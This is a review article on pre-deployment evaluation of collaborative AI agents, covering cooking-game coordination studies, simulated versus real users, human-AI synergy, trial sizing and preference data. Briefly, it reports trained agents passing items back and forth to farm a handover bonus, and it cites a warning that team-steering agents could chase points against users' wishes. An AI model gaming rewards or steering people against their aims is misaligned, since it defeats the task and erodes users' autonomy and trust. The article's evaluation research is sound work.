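# Evaluating collaborative AI agents before deployment: human preference data, domain checks and human oversight

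## What a collaborative AI agent is and what has to be decided before release

A collaborative AI agent, also called an AI teammate, is a computer system that works with one or more people on a shared task, taking its own actions and adapting to theirs. The people and the agent together form a human-AI team. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of how AI could work alongside people in military operations, adopts an earlier definition of such a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to coordinate to complete a task. Before a developer releases a collaborative agent, somebody has to decide whether it is fit to work with the people who will encounter it. The tests and reviews behind that decision make up its pre-deployment evaluation. They have to cover the people as well as the software, because the quality of the work depends on both.

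### Tools, teammates and agents that work alone

According to the National Academies committee, an AI system on a team must do work that is interdependent with the work of others and have some freedom in carrying out its part. A tool returns an output and leaves the rest to its user. The committee does not count a map or a helmet as a team member, even though an infantry soldier may rely heavily on either. An agent that works alone has freedom in how it works, but it only receives a goal and returns a result, so its work is not interdependent with anyone else's.

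Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide the range between these extremes into five levels according to the user's role. They keep the model, its tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) constant and vary only that role. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries while the user plans and does most of the work. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, the two divide the steps and write into a shared document, and the user can take over any part at any time. As the agent's autonomy increases further, the user becomes a consultant, then an approver, and finally an observer of an agent that makes every decision. Developers therefore choose how much an agent collaborates, separately from how capable it is, and test results for a model running alone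 do not carry over to the same model working with a user as a partner.

The meaning of "collaborator" varies between schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes a scheme in which "collaborator" is level 3 and describes the AI. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, it is level 2 and describes the user.

The stakes vary widely among collaborative agents. In a cooperative video game, an agent may control one cook in a kitchen while a person controls another, and the worst outcome is a low score. A clinical assistant might read a patient's record during a consultation, propose tests, prepare the orders and revise them when the doctor disagrees. A program that only marks a suspicious patch on a scan would be a tool rather than a collaborative agent. A coding agent edits and runs software under a person's direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent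 returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

Some researchers object to calling any of these systems a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools", because "teammate" may lead users to expect more than designers can deliver and may obscure that the person is in control. The National Academies committee concedes that current systems fall well short of a good teammate, but keeps the word because it directs attention to coordination. The committee rejects the view that team members must have equal authority or responsibility, and notes that researchers generally agree a human should be in charge.

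### Why testing the software alone is not enough

People change how they work once they have an agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. The company takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, though it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks unusual. A trial with first-day users therefore doesn't measure how people will work with the agent some months later.

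The agent's behaviour in turn depends on the person using it. In the 400,000 coding sessions, a novice's request led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about twelve. Novice sessions met Anthropic's strictest measure of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, so harder tasks do not explain the gap. But a model inferred each user's expertise from the session transcript, and users may look more expert when a session goes well. Even with that caution, no single success rate describes the agent for all users.

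Groups also develop coordination habits that work only because everyone shares them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the cooperative card game Hanabi. Agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a code no person would guess. An opponent's mistake helps an agent in a competitive game, but a partner's unexpected move in a cooperative game hurts both players. In a small game the paper uses as an illustration, an agent plans for a joint payoff of 8 but gets 1 when the person takes the branch it didn't expect.

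Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game, to study the problem. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and both receive the same points. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks collide. In others, a counter divides the room and neither cook can finish a soup alone. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated human play. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

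Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner the agent has never trained with. Researchers often test for it by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one Overcooked-AI kitchen, a self-trained agent averaged 158 points with its own copy but 32 with partners that had learned by the same method in separate runs. A developer who tested the agent only with its own copy would have missed this drop.

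### Two meanings of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers two activities that happen at different times and often involve different people. One is the release decision, in which accountable people use an agent's evaluation results to decide whether to deploy, restrict, delay or refuse it. The other is supervision during use, in which an overseer, often the person working with the agent, notices and corrects its errors as they occur.

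US defence policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force. The National Academies report explains that this means wider human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why a weapon is used, rather than control in real time. Real-time supervision has different requirements. A NATO working group cited in the same report held that a person in meaningful control needs freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

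The two activities depend on each other. A hospital that approves a clinical assistant because a doctor will check every order is assuming that the doctor will really check. The coding agent's 97% approval rate suggests that anyone deciding on a release should test such an assumption first, though it does not prove that the agent's users are careless.

### An agent trained to steer its team

Developers commonly prepare agents to work with strangers by training them with varied simulated partners, which are programs that stand in for human teammates. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that this variety is not enough when teams have more than two members and communication is poor. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), adds rewards that encourage good teamwork.

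Training begins with five artificial teams playing Overcooked-AI. Besides the game's own points, each agent earns a bonus for prompting teammates to follow up on its actions. At every step, the program identifies the action that would change the kitchen most, such as moving an object, and estimates twice how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next four steps. The first estimate uses only the current state of the kitchen, while the second also uses what the agent has just done. If the agent's action raises the estimate, the agent earns the increase, averaged over its teammates. For example, putting an onion within a teammate's reach earns the bonus if it makes the teammate more likely to carry on the job. A second bonus rewards actions that are unusual among the five teams, which keeps them from all developing the same habits.

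Sheng and Paleja also tried the simpler method of rewarding hand-overs directly, but some of the resulting agents passed items back and forth to collect the bonus. In a simulated three-agent kitchen, agents trained this way scored 48 on average, compared with 105 for agents trained without any bonus and 156 for agents trained with the bonus for follow-up.

The agent then learns to steer a team towards patterns of play that scored well before. A second program takes the last 20 steps of play and estimates how closely they resemble the style of each of the five teams. Each team has a rating between 0 and 1 based on its past scores, and the program averages these ratings, weighted by resemblance. If the average is higher ten steps later, the agent earns a bonus in proportion to the gain. For example, if there were only two teams, rated 1 and 0.2, play that resembled both equally would have an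 average of 0.6. If the resemblance to the better team then rose to 75%, the average would rise to 0.8. The patterns come from artificial teams and the ratings come from game points, so no one asks people at any stage which way of working they would prefer.

Sheng and Paleja then tested the agent with 30 people aged 20 to 35, 23 men and 7 women. Ten people each played with just a machine partner, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, with the machine as a third player. Everyone played nine games, one in each of three kitchens with each of three agents. They compared IBTS with MEP, which learns with partners selected for their variety, and GAMMA, which learns with partners produced by a generative model. Players could not speak to each other, and the game advanced only when every player had chosen an action, so the machine had no speed advantage.

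| Team | Kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person and the agent | Forced Coordination | no significant gain | | |
| | Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = 0.039) | 173.7 (p = 0.0039) |
| | Asymmetric Advantages | no significant gain | | |
| Two people and the agent | Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = 0.035) | 423.0 (p = 0.035) |
| | Pipeline | no significant gain | | |
| | Asymmetric Advantages | no significant gain | | |

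The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good. Four of the twelve planned comparisons were statistically significant, and no kitchen showed a significant gain at both team sizes. With only ten players or teams in each condition, the agents in the other eight comparisons may or may not really differ. The gains that appeared were moderate. A soup taken from first onion to serving is worth 34 points, so the lead over MEP in the Pipeline kitchen was about one extra soup per game. The paper's general statement that IBTS improves team performance is broader than its results with people support.

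Participants also rated their partners on fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. They generally rated IBTS more favourably than the other two agents, but in the three-member teams they still trusted machine partners less than human teammates. Sheng and Paleja conclude that better performance alone may not close that gap.

They also warn that an agent that steers people could disrupt the coordination that people already have with each other, or pursue points even when this conflicts with what its users want. Before deploying such agents outside the laboratory, they say, developers should therefore evaluate them with "human preference data, safety constraints, and domain-specific oversight", so that better coordination does not undermine users' autonomy, fair treatment or trust. The paper gives no further detail. "Domain-specific oversight" could mean that experts in the field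 review the agent before release, or that a trained person supervises it while it is in use, and a developer would have to arrange the two quite differently.

### What the study can and cannot tell someone deciding on release

For a release decision, the study offers evidence that an agent trained without human data can work with strangers who are not allowed to talk, and can sometimes outscore strong rivals. It also shows that researchers can collect scores and trust ratings in the same session of about an hour. It leaves these questions open:

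- Would the result hold for other people and other settings? Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained in a single kitchen failed in simulated tests on 100 new ones. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, go further and call the original game unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination. Most failures in it, they found, come from agents meeting unfamiliar situations, and both players can see everything, which is rarely true at work.
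- Did people get the kind of help they wanted? A score cannot settle this. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook tomato soup and a score-trained partner that ruins the plan, because onion soup is more efficient. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, paired people with four agents in a kitchen where cooperation was optional. The agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that people started, and scores there had little to do with how much the partners cooperated.
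- What would an error cost? A misplaced onion wastes a few seconds. A wrong drug order or a deleted database calls for tests that a cooking game cannot supply.
- Who benefits? Each team received one score, which cannot show whether the agent helped one member more than the other, or worked less well for some groups of users.
- Could people decline to be steered? Participants knew nothing about how the agents worked, and the study did not measure whether they noticed any influence or could resist it.
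- Could they catch and correct a mistake? Players could move, wait or handle objects. They had no means of pausing or overruling the agent, so the experiment did not test supervision.
- How much evidence is enough, and who judges it? Sheng and Paleja name the kinds of evidence they want but set no pass mark, and they do not say who should make the decision. A developer has to look for those answers in law, in technical standards and in the rules of the field where the agent will work.

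## Testing the agent with simulated partners and real people

Developers usually test a collaborative agent with programs before testing it with people, because programs cost little and can play thousands of games overnight. Sheng and Paleja tested their cooking agent in that order. The table lists the possible partners, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test partner | What it costs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
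|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | Computing time | Whether the agent can do the task at all | Every partner with different habits |
| Scripted partner | Programming time for each behaviour | How the agent responds to one known behaviour | Anything outside the script |
| Model learned from human play | A stock of recorded human play | How the agent copes with common human moves and mistakes | How people change once they meet this agent |
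| Language model given a goal and a personality | A fee for each conversation | Failures over long conversations and many tasks | Vague, impatient or unusual users |
| Recruited strangers | Pay, recruitment and ethics review | How real people fare at a first meeting | Expertise, real stakes and long-term habits |
| The people who will use the agent | Professional pay, access to real work and privacy safeguards | What becomes of the agent's work on the job | Rare errors and slow changes |

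Few projects can afford all six. A developer who relies on the cheaper partners needs to know how well results with them predict results with people, and several recent studies have measured this directly.

### Copies, scripts and models of human play

The earlier Overcooked results showed that an agent's high score with a copy of itself is weak evidence of how well it will play with other partners. According to *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), the agent has learned to expect a partner that plays perfectly or plays as it does.

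A scripted partner helps isolate a single fault. Biswas and colleagues programmed a cook that places onions on a shared counter and leaves its partner to put them in the pot. They paired it with four agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) that had all trained with varied simulated partners. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and scored nothing, while MEP ignored 76% and COLE 89%. A human partner would probably have given up on the plan and cooked alone, which would have raised the score and hidden the fault.

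Simulated partners are also easy to swap in the middle of a task, as happens at work when shifts change. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with an agent that infers its partner's style of play. A version that could not revise its first inference scored noticeably worse after the switch.

Models learned from human play are meant to bring some of the irregularity of human behavior into the test. Before bringing in real players, You and colleagues tested their agent with a program whose settings were fitted to human data, in five kitchens the agent had never seen. Biswas and colleagues tested their four agents with copies, a learned human model and people, so their results show how much the choice of partner matters. The table gives average scores in a kitchen where either cook could finish a soup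 alone and in one where neither could.

| Agent | Cooperation optional: copy | Learned model | People | Cooperation required: copy | Learned model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 | 140 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 | 100 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 60 | 100 | 23 | 80 | 120 | 35 |

Every agent scored higher with the learned model than with people, in two cases more than four times as high. Where cooperation was optional, HSP came first with the learned model but third with people, while COLE went from joint last to first. A developer using the simulated scores alone would therefore have picked HSP over agents that scored higher with people. People play more slowly than programs, which may explain part of the drop in scores, and the final sample of 31 people is too small to settle the ranking.

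### Language models in the role of the user

To test an agent that works through conversation, developers often have a language model play the user, giving it a goal and sometimes a personality. A common test of this kind is τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop. The agent looks up and changes records in a database, and it passes if the final database matches the expected one.

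In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people, and then 31 language models, play the customer in 165 of these tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching a success rate of up to 77.8%.

The transcripts suggest why. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at the outset, so the agent didn't need to ask for them, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". They combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each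 other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Prompting one model to behave more like the people improved some of its habits but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

The same study casts doubt on the automatic pass-or-fail verdicts. People judged 71% of the failed conversations to be successful, and a third of the passed ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may be due to customers' mistakes, since a customer can be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. A developer should find out whether the automatic check or the customer was wrong before treating either verdict as correct.

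In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They grouped participants by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four shopping tasks from a pool of 18 with an agent built on GPT-4o. The table compares the groups aged 18 to 34.

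| Group, aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Gap between simulated and real users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

To calculate the gap, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, found the absolute difference between the two success rates at each level, and averaged these differences, weighting each level by its number of human attempts. Success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but they did between the American dialects, and that difference widened with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English,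 though the latter group had only 22 people.

Seshadri and colleagues assigned difficulty by running each task five times with a simulated user. The agent may have failed some tasks all five times by chance, and those tasks would look easier in any repeat. This inflates the gap for every group, but it can't easily explain why the gap is larger for some groups, since all of them drew on the same tasks.

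Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong faults. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. With people, most failures began with the user, who had misunderstood an instruction or followed only part of it. An agent meant for real customers has to catch such mistakes, and simulated users who never make them can't test whether it does.

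Results also depend on which model plays the user. In the shopping tasks, changing only that model moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with varying amounts of human participation, an agent built on GPT-4.1 solved between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models played the user. It did better with each of the four than alone, but the size of the improvement varied.

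### Checking the simulator itself

An obvious remedy is to train the simulated user on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Yue et al., 2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, cites research in which assistants did substantially worse with simulated users trained this way, and attributes the drop to weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had not exposed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues are less convinced, because the four specialised models they tried also lowered the agent's success rate but followed instructions poorly and resembled people less than many ordinary models did. A lower success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the simulated user is more realistic.

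Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, had more success with a narrow task. They trained small models on about 88,000 technical support conversations from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared whole conversations, both real and generated, and rated the best model almost as realistic as actual customers. A classifier (a program trained to tell real text from generated text) was still right 97.7% of the time, partly because the model also wrote the support assistant's messages. When the model wrote only single customer messages inside real conversations, the classifier was right 78% of the time.

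Veyret and colleagues suggest that each generated conversation can be plausible on its own while the whole set is unrepresentative. This matters for evaluation because an agent's success rate depends on how often awkward customers turn up. Asking another language model to judge realism is risky, because in this study the judge rated customers played by an ordinary prompted model as more coherent than real ones.

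Existing methods of scoring simulators also miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users. One made the user approve broken work, another removed the user's requirements, and a third made the user favour one agent over the others. They then checked whether four published methods gave the faulty users lower marks. Two methods detected six faults, one detected five, and the version based on the index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. No method detected the favouritism, although it changed the ranking of the agents. Some combined scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work.

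Their alternative checks whether a simulator ranks agents the same way a trusted reference does, whether its users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the aims, requirements and manner of the person it represents. This method caught all ten faults, but the same team had chosen them. When they applied it to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent, no simulator was best on all three checks.

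For now, the advice from Zhou, Sun and colleagues seems sound. A developer can compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Strangers and intended users

A trial with strangers can be inexpensive. After testing programs with each other, Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play three four-minute rounds of a harder version of Overcooked, each with a different agent. They paid each person $7 plus a bonus of up to $3, for a total of $833 to $1,190 before platform fees. They slowed the agents to human speed, asked trap questions and removed people who were inactive or answered those questions incorrectly. Judging from the reported test statistics, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of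 ratings, so a developer should recruit many more people than it needs.

The new agent scored significantly higher with people than the two agents it was compared with. But people who play with an agent for four minutes bring no professional knowledge to the game and have nothing at stake. To learn what happens when an agent is used in real work, a developer has to observe the people who do that work.

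*KOLAB*, a dataset from October 2026, is the broadest record of this kind so far. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 professionals from 40 occupations and paid them $100 each, with a bonus for extra time. Each professional brought problems from their own job, planned the work in at least five steps, and did it with the AI system Claude in two recorded sessions of about an hour each. The dataset contains 115 hours of video covering 100 pieces of work. In one, an architect asked Claude for a room layout, then rebuilt the walls in a design program, keeping Claude's zoning but correcting the lobby and storage areas. Claude could not see these corrections because the architect made them outside the chat.

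Two annotators used the recordings to label what people did with 692 of the agents' contributions. People adopted 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Legal professionals modified 41% of the contributions they received, about twice the rate in any other field.

Hayati and colleagues then tested whether leading models could predict these responses. They gave each model the recording from the person's request to the moment the agent delivered its work, and the model predicted whether the person would adopt, modify or reject that work. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three responses. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "adopt" scores 0.27. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 and GPT-6 Astra, on about half the cases, scored 0.51. On rejections alone, no leading model scored above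 0.25. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not reliably improve their predictions.

Even when the video included what the person did next, the leading models scored only between 0.59 and 0.71. They also estimated people's satisfaction poorly. The correlation between their estimates and people's own ratings ranged from almost zero for the Gemini models to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. Always guessing the most common rating gave a smaller average error than any of the models.

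Given these results, a model used to review recordings in place of the users to save money would at present miss many of the cases in which they discarded the agent's work. Models given only the chat logs were worse at recognising rejections than models given the video, probably because people often discard work after they have left the conversation.

In Kolab, nobody did the same work without the agent, so the recordings can't show whether the agent helped. A release trial should include that comparison.

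### Comparing the person, the AI and the team

A trial that can answer that question compares three results on equivalent tasks: the person working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together. Synergy is the team's result minus the better of the other two:

synergy = team − max(person alone, AI alone)

Suppose a person scores 70 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and the team scores 77. The person gains 7 points from the agent, but synergy is minus 3 because the AI scores higher alone. A trial that didn't test the AI alone would show only the gain. When synergy is negative, the developer should find out where the collaboration loses points. Negative synergy isn't enough to decide whether to release the agent, since a law or professional rule may require a person to take part, and the score may leave out things that matter.

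A developer can have each participant work both alone and with the agent, or divide participants into separate groups. Having everyone do both requires fewer people because each person's results are compared with their own. The tasks must then be different but equally hard, and the order of the conditions must be random so that practice or tiredness doesn't favour one of them. Separate groups, assigned at random, are safer when working with the agent is likely to change how people work alone afterwards. The AI-alone condition needs no participants, but the developer should run it several times on the same tasks because the agent's output varies.

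Participants also need time to learn how the agent behaves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 papers on people working with AI and found that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn. There was tentative evidence that synergy was higher when people found out whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also received this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. A trial should therefore include practice tasks with feedback, and report early and late performance separately.

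Before the first participant starts, the developer should write down the main measure, the planned comparisons and the rules for excluding people. Otherwise, an analyst who tries enough analyses can easily find a favourable result by chance. If an agent makes no difference and the analyst runs twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

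### What such trials have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of experiments on human-AI teams. It is now mainly of historical interest because its 106 experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research used generative AI. It reports results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between participants. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23), which means synergy was negative.

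The average conceals a pattern. When people were better than the AI, teams usually beat both. When the AI was better, teams usually fell short of it. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks on which the AI was equally accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the results for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Person's gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
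| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so this judgement mattered a great deal.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search the literature and extract the results, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The conclusion barely changed, with human-AI teams again doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better in both comparisons, though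 experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the update came with a result for the AI alone, so most of the experiments could not have detected negative synergy. The update also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the systems in it are older than those on the market in December 2026. The earlier pattern suggests that stronger models will probably raise people's scores further while making it harder for a person to improve on the AI's work, but the update does not test this.

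Conversation may affect how well people and AI work together. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two older models. People got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o got 71% right alone and raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, which would put the team around 8 points above the model. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39% right alone, but working with it still raised people's scores by 16 points.

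Riedl and Weidmann contrast the dialogue data with a second dataset, in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and could not reply to it. In that dataset, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question the agent may protect users from its mistakes, although the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and models. Everyone in the dialogue data worked alone first, so Riedl and Weidmann used answers from another part of the experiment to check that practice had not produced the gain.

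With GPT-4o, people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions, and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. A trial should report these separately, because the average gain doesn't show the harmful changes, which might matter more than the helpful ones in a hospital. Skill at working with AI was also partly distinct from skill at working alone, so the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. A trial that recruits only top performers may therefore reveal little about how well their colleagues would work with AI.

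### How many people a trial needs

When each person works in two conditions, the approximate number of participants is:

n = 7.85 / d²

Here d is the average difference between the conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. A trial sized by this formula has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the normal distribution value for the 5% significance level and 0.84 is the value for the 80% chance of detection.

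Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 takes 32 people, and detecting a small one of 0.2 takes 197. With ten people or pairs, the number in each condition of Sheng and Paleja's study, a test can reliably detect only effects of at least √(7.85/10), or about 0.9. The formula slightly underestimates this threshold for small samples, and an exact calculation gives a figure nearer 1.0.

In the earlier example, the number of participants needed depends on the question. If the standard deviation of each difference is 10 points, detecting the person's gain of 7 points (an effect size of 0.7) takes 17 participants, while detecting the team's shortfall of 3 points against the AI (an effect size of 0.3) takes 88. A trial just large enough to show that the agent helps will probably be too small to show whether the team falls short of the AI alone.

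With separate groups, each group needs about 15.7/d² people, where d now depends on how much scores vary between people. For an effect of 0.5, that is 63 people per group. In either design, the developer should count people, or whole teams where people work together, rather than the games or messages they produce. Ten people who play nine games each give a sample of ten. Comparing results between groups of users requires a still larger sample.

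### When a good score hides poor cooperation

Even a large trial can mislead if it records only the team's score. In a kitchen where either cook can make soup alone, a person can work around a useless partner and still score well. Biswas and colleagues therefore measured how much each player relied on the other's actions.

They describe every action by the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates. Putting an onion on the counter creates the condition "onion on counter", and picking it up needs that condition. When one player's action creates a condition that the other's later action needs, the two actions count as an interdependence. It is constructive if the object ends up in a finished soup and the players haven't merely passed it back and forth. The second requirement would exclude the pointless hand-overs that Sheng and Paleja saw when they rewarded passing directly.

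The measure is needed because teams can earn the same score with very different amounts of constructive interdependence. When agents played with copies of themselves in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but the COLE team averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP team 1.8.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. The correlation between how much teams cooperated and how well they scored was 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation and 0.19 in the one where it was optional. Teams of people and the COLE agent scored higher in the optional kitchen (76 against 57), but averaged fewer constructive interdependencies there (1.9 against 11.4). Even when cooperation was required, the agents failed to take up between 37% and 41% of the exchanges that people started.

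A team score thus reasonably measures cooperation only when nobody can do the job alone. Much office work can be done alone, so an agent that ignores a colleague's half-finished draft may still produce an acceptable report. Where software records who did what, a developer could count how often the agent builds on what people hand it. In early experiments, Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence to the training reward, and agents cooperated more with little change in their scores.

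More interdependence is not always better, however, because some people prefer to divide the work and do their own part. The developer can't tell from a count of exchanges whether an agent is accommodating that preference or ignoring its partner, and has to ask the people involved.

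## Collecting and analysing human preference data

Human preference data record which agent, action or outcome people favour. A developer can collect them by asking people how they want to work with an agent or by watching what they choose. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suggested using such data to adjust and filter agents before deployment. They also raised the problem, which remains today, of deciding how to combine people's preferences, or whose to follow, when they disagree.

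### Scores and preferences can disagree

Strouse and colleagues' study introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), one of the four agents that Biswas and colleagues later tested. An FCP agent trains with partners taken from the beginning, middle and end of their training, so it plays with both weak and strong partners. In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with different partners. After every two games, they reported on a five-point scale which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. FCP scored highest, and people preferred it to every other agent. Two of the other agents did not differ significantly in the number of soups delivered, yet people clearly preferred the one that had trained with a model of human play (p = 0.003).

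*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found a sharper disagreement between scores and preferences. In Hanabi, a card game, players see their partner's cards but not their own. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each of two agents, without being told which was which. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer, while Other-Play had learned the game through a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and preferred playing with it. One player scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating.

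Experienced players rated Other-Play much worse than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. A trial with novices could therefore miss the objections of the professionals who will use an agent. Some players also reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate with it, which an analyst could easily misread as a sign that it was easy to work with.

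These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, and later ones have more mixed results. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used Hanabi again, with 241 people. This time some learned agents received the highest ratings, so people do not dislike learned agents in general. But the correlation between a team's score and the player's rating of the teamwork was only 0.20 to 0.35, so scores account for at most about 12% of the variation in ratings.

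Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, built Overcooked agents that first choose a job, such as fetching an onion, and then work out the movements. They compared these agents with two older types in trials with 47 and 24 people. The new agents scored higher, and people preferred them 58% and 65% of the time. Scores and preferences agreed within each trial but not between trials. Agents trained with a model of human play generally scored lower than those trained by the FCP method, but people rated them higher on every question. Because these ratings came from separate groups who played with different pairs of agents, they are only a hint that people like partners who play as people do.

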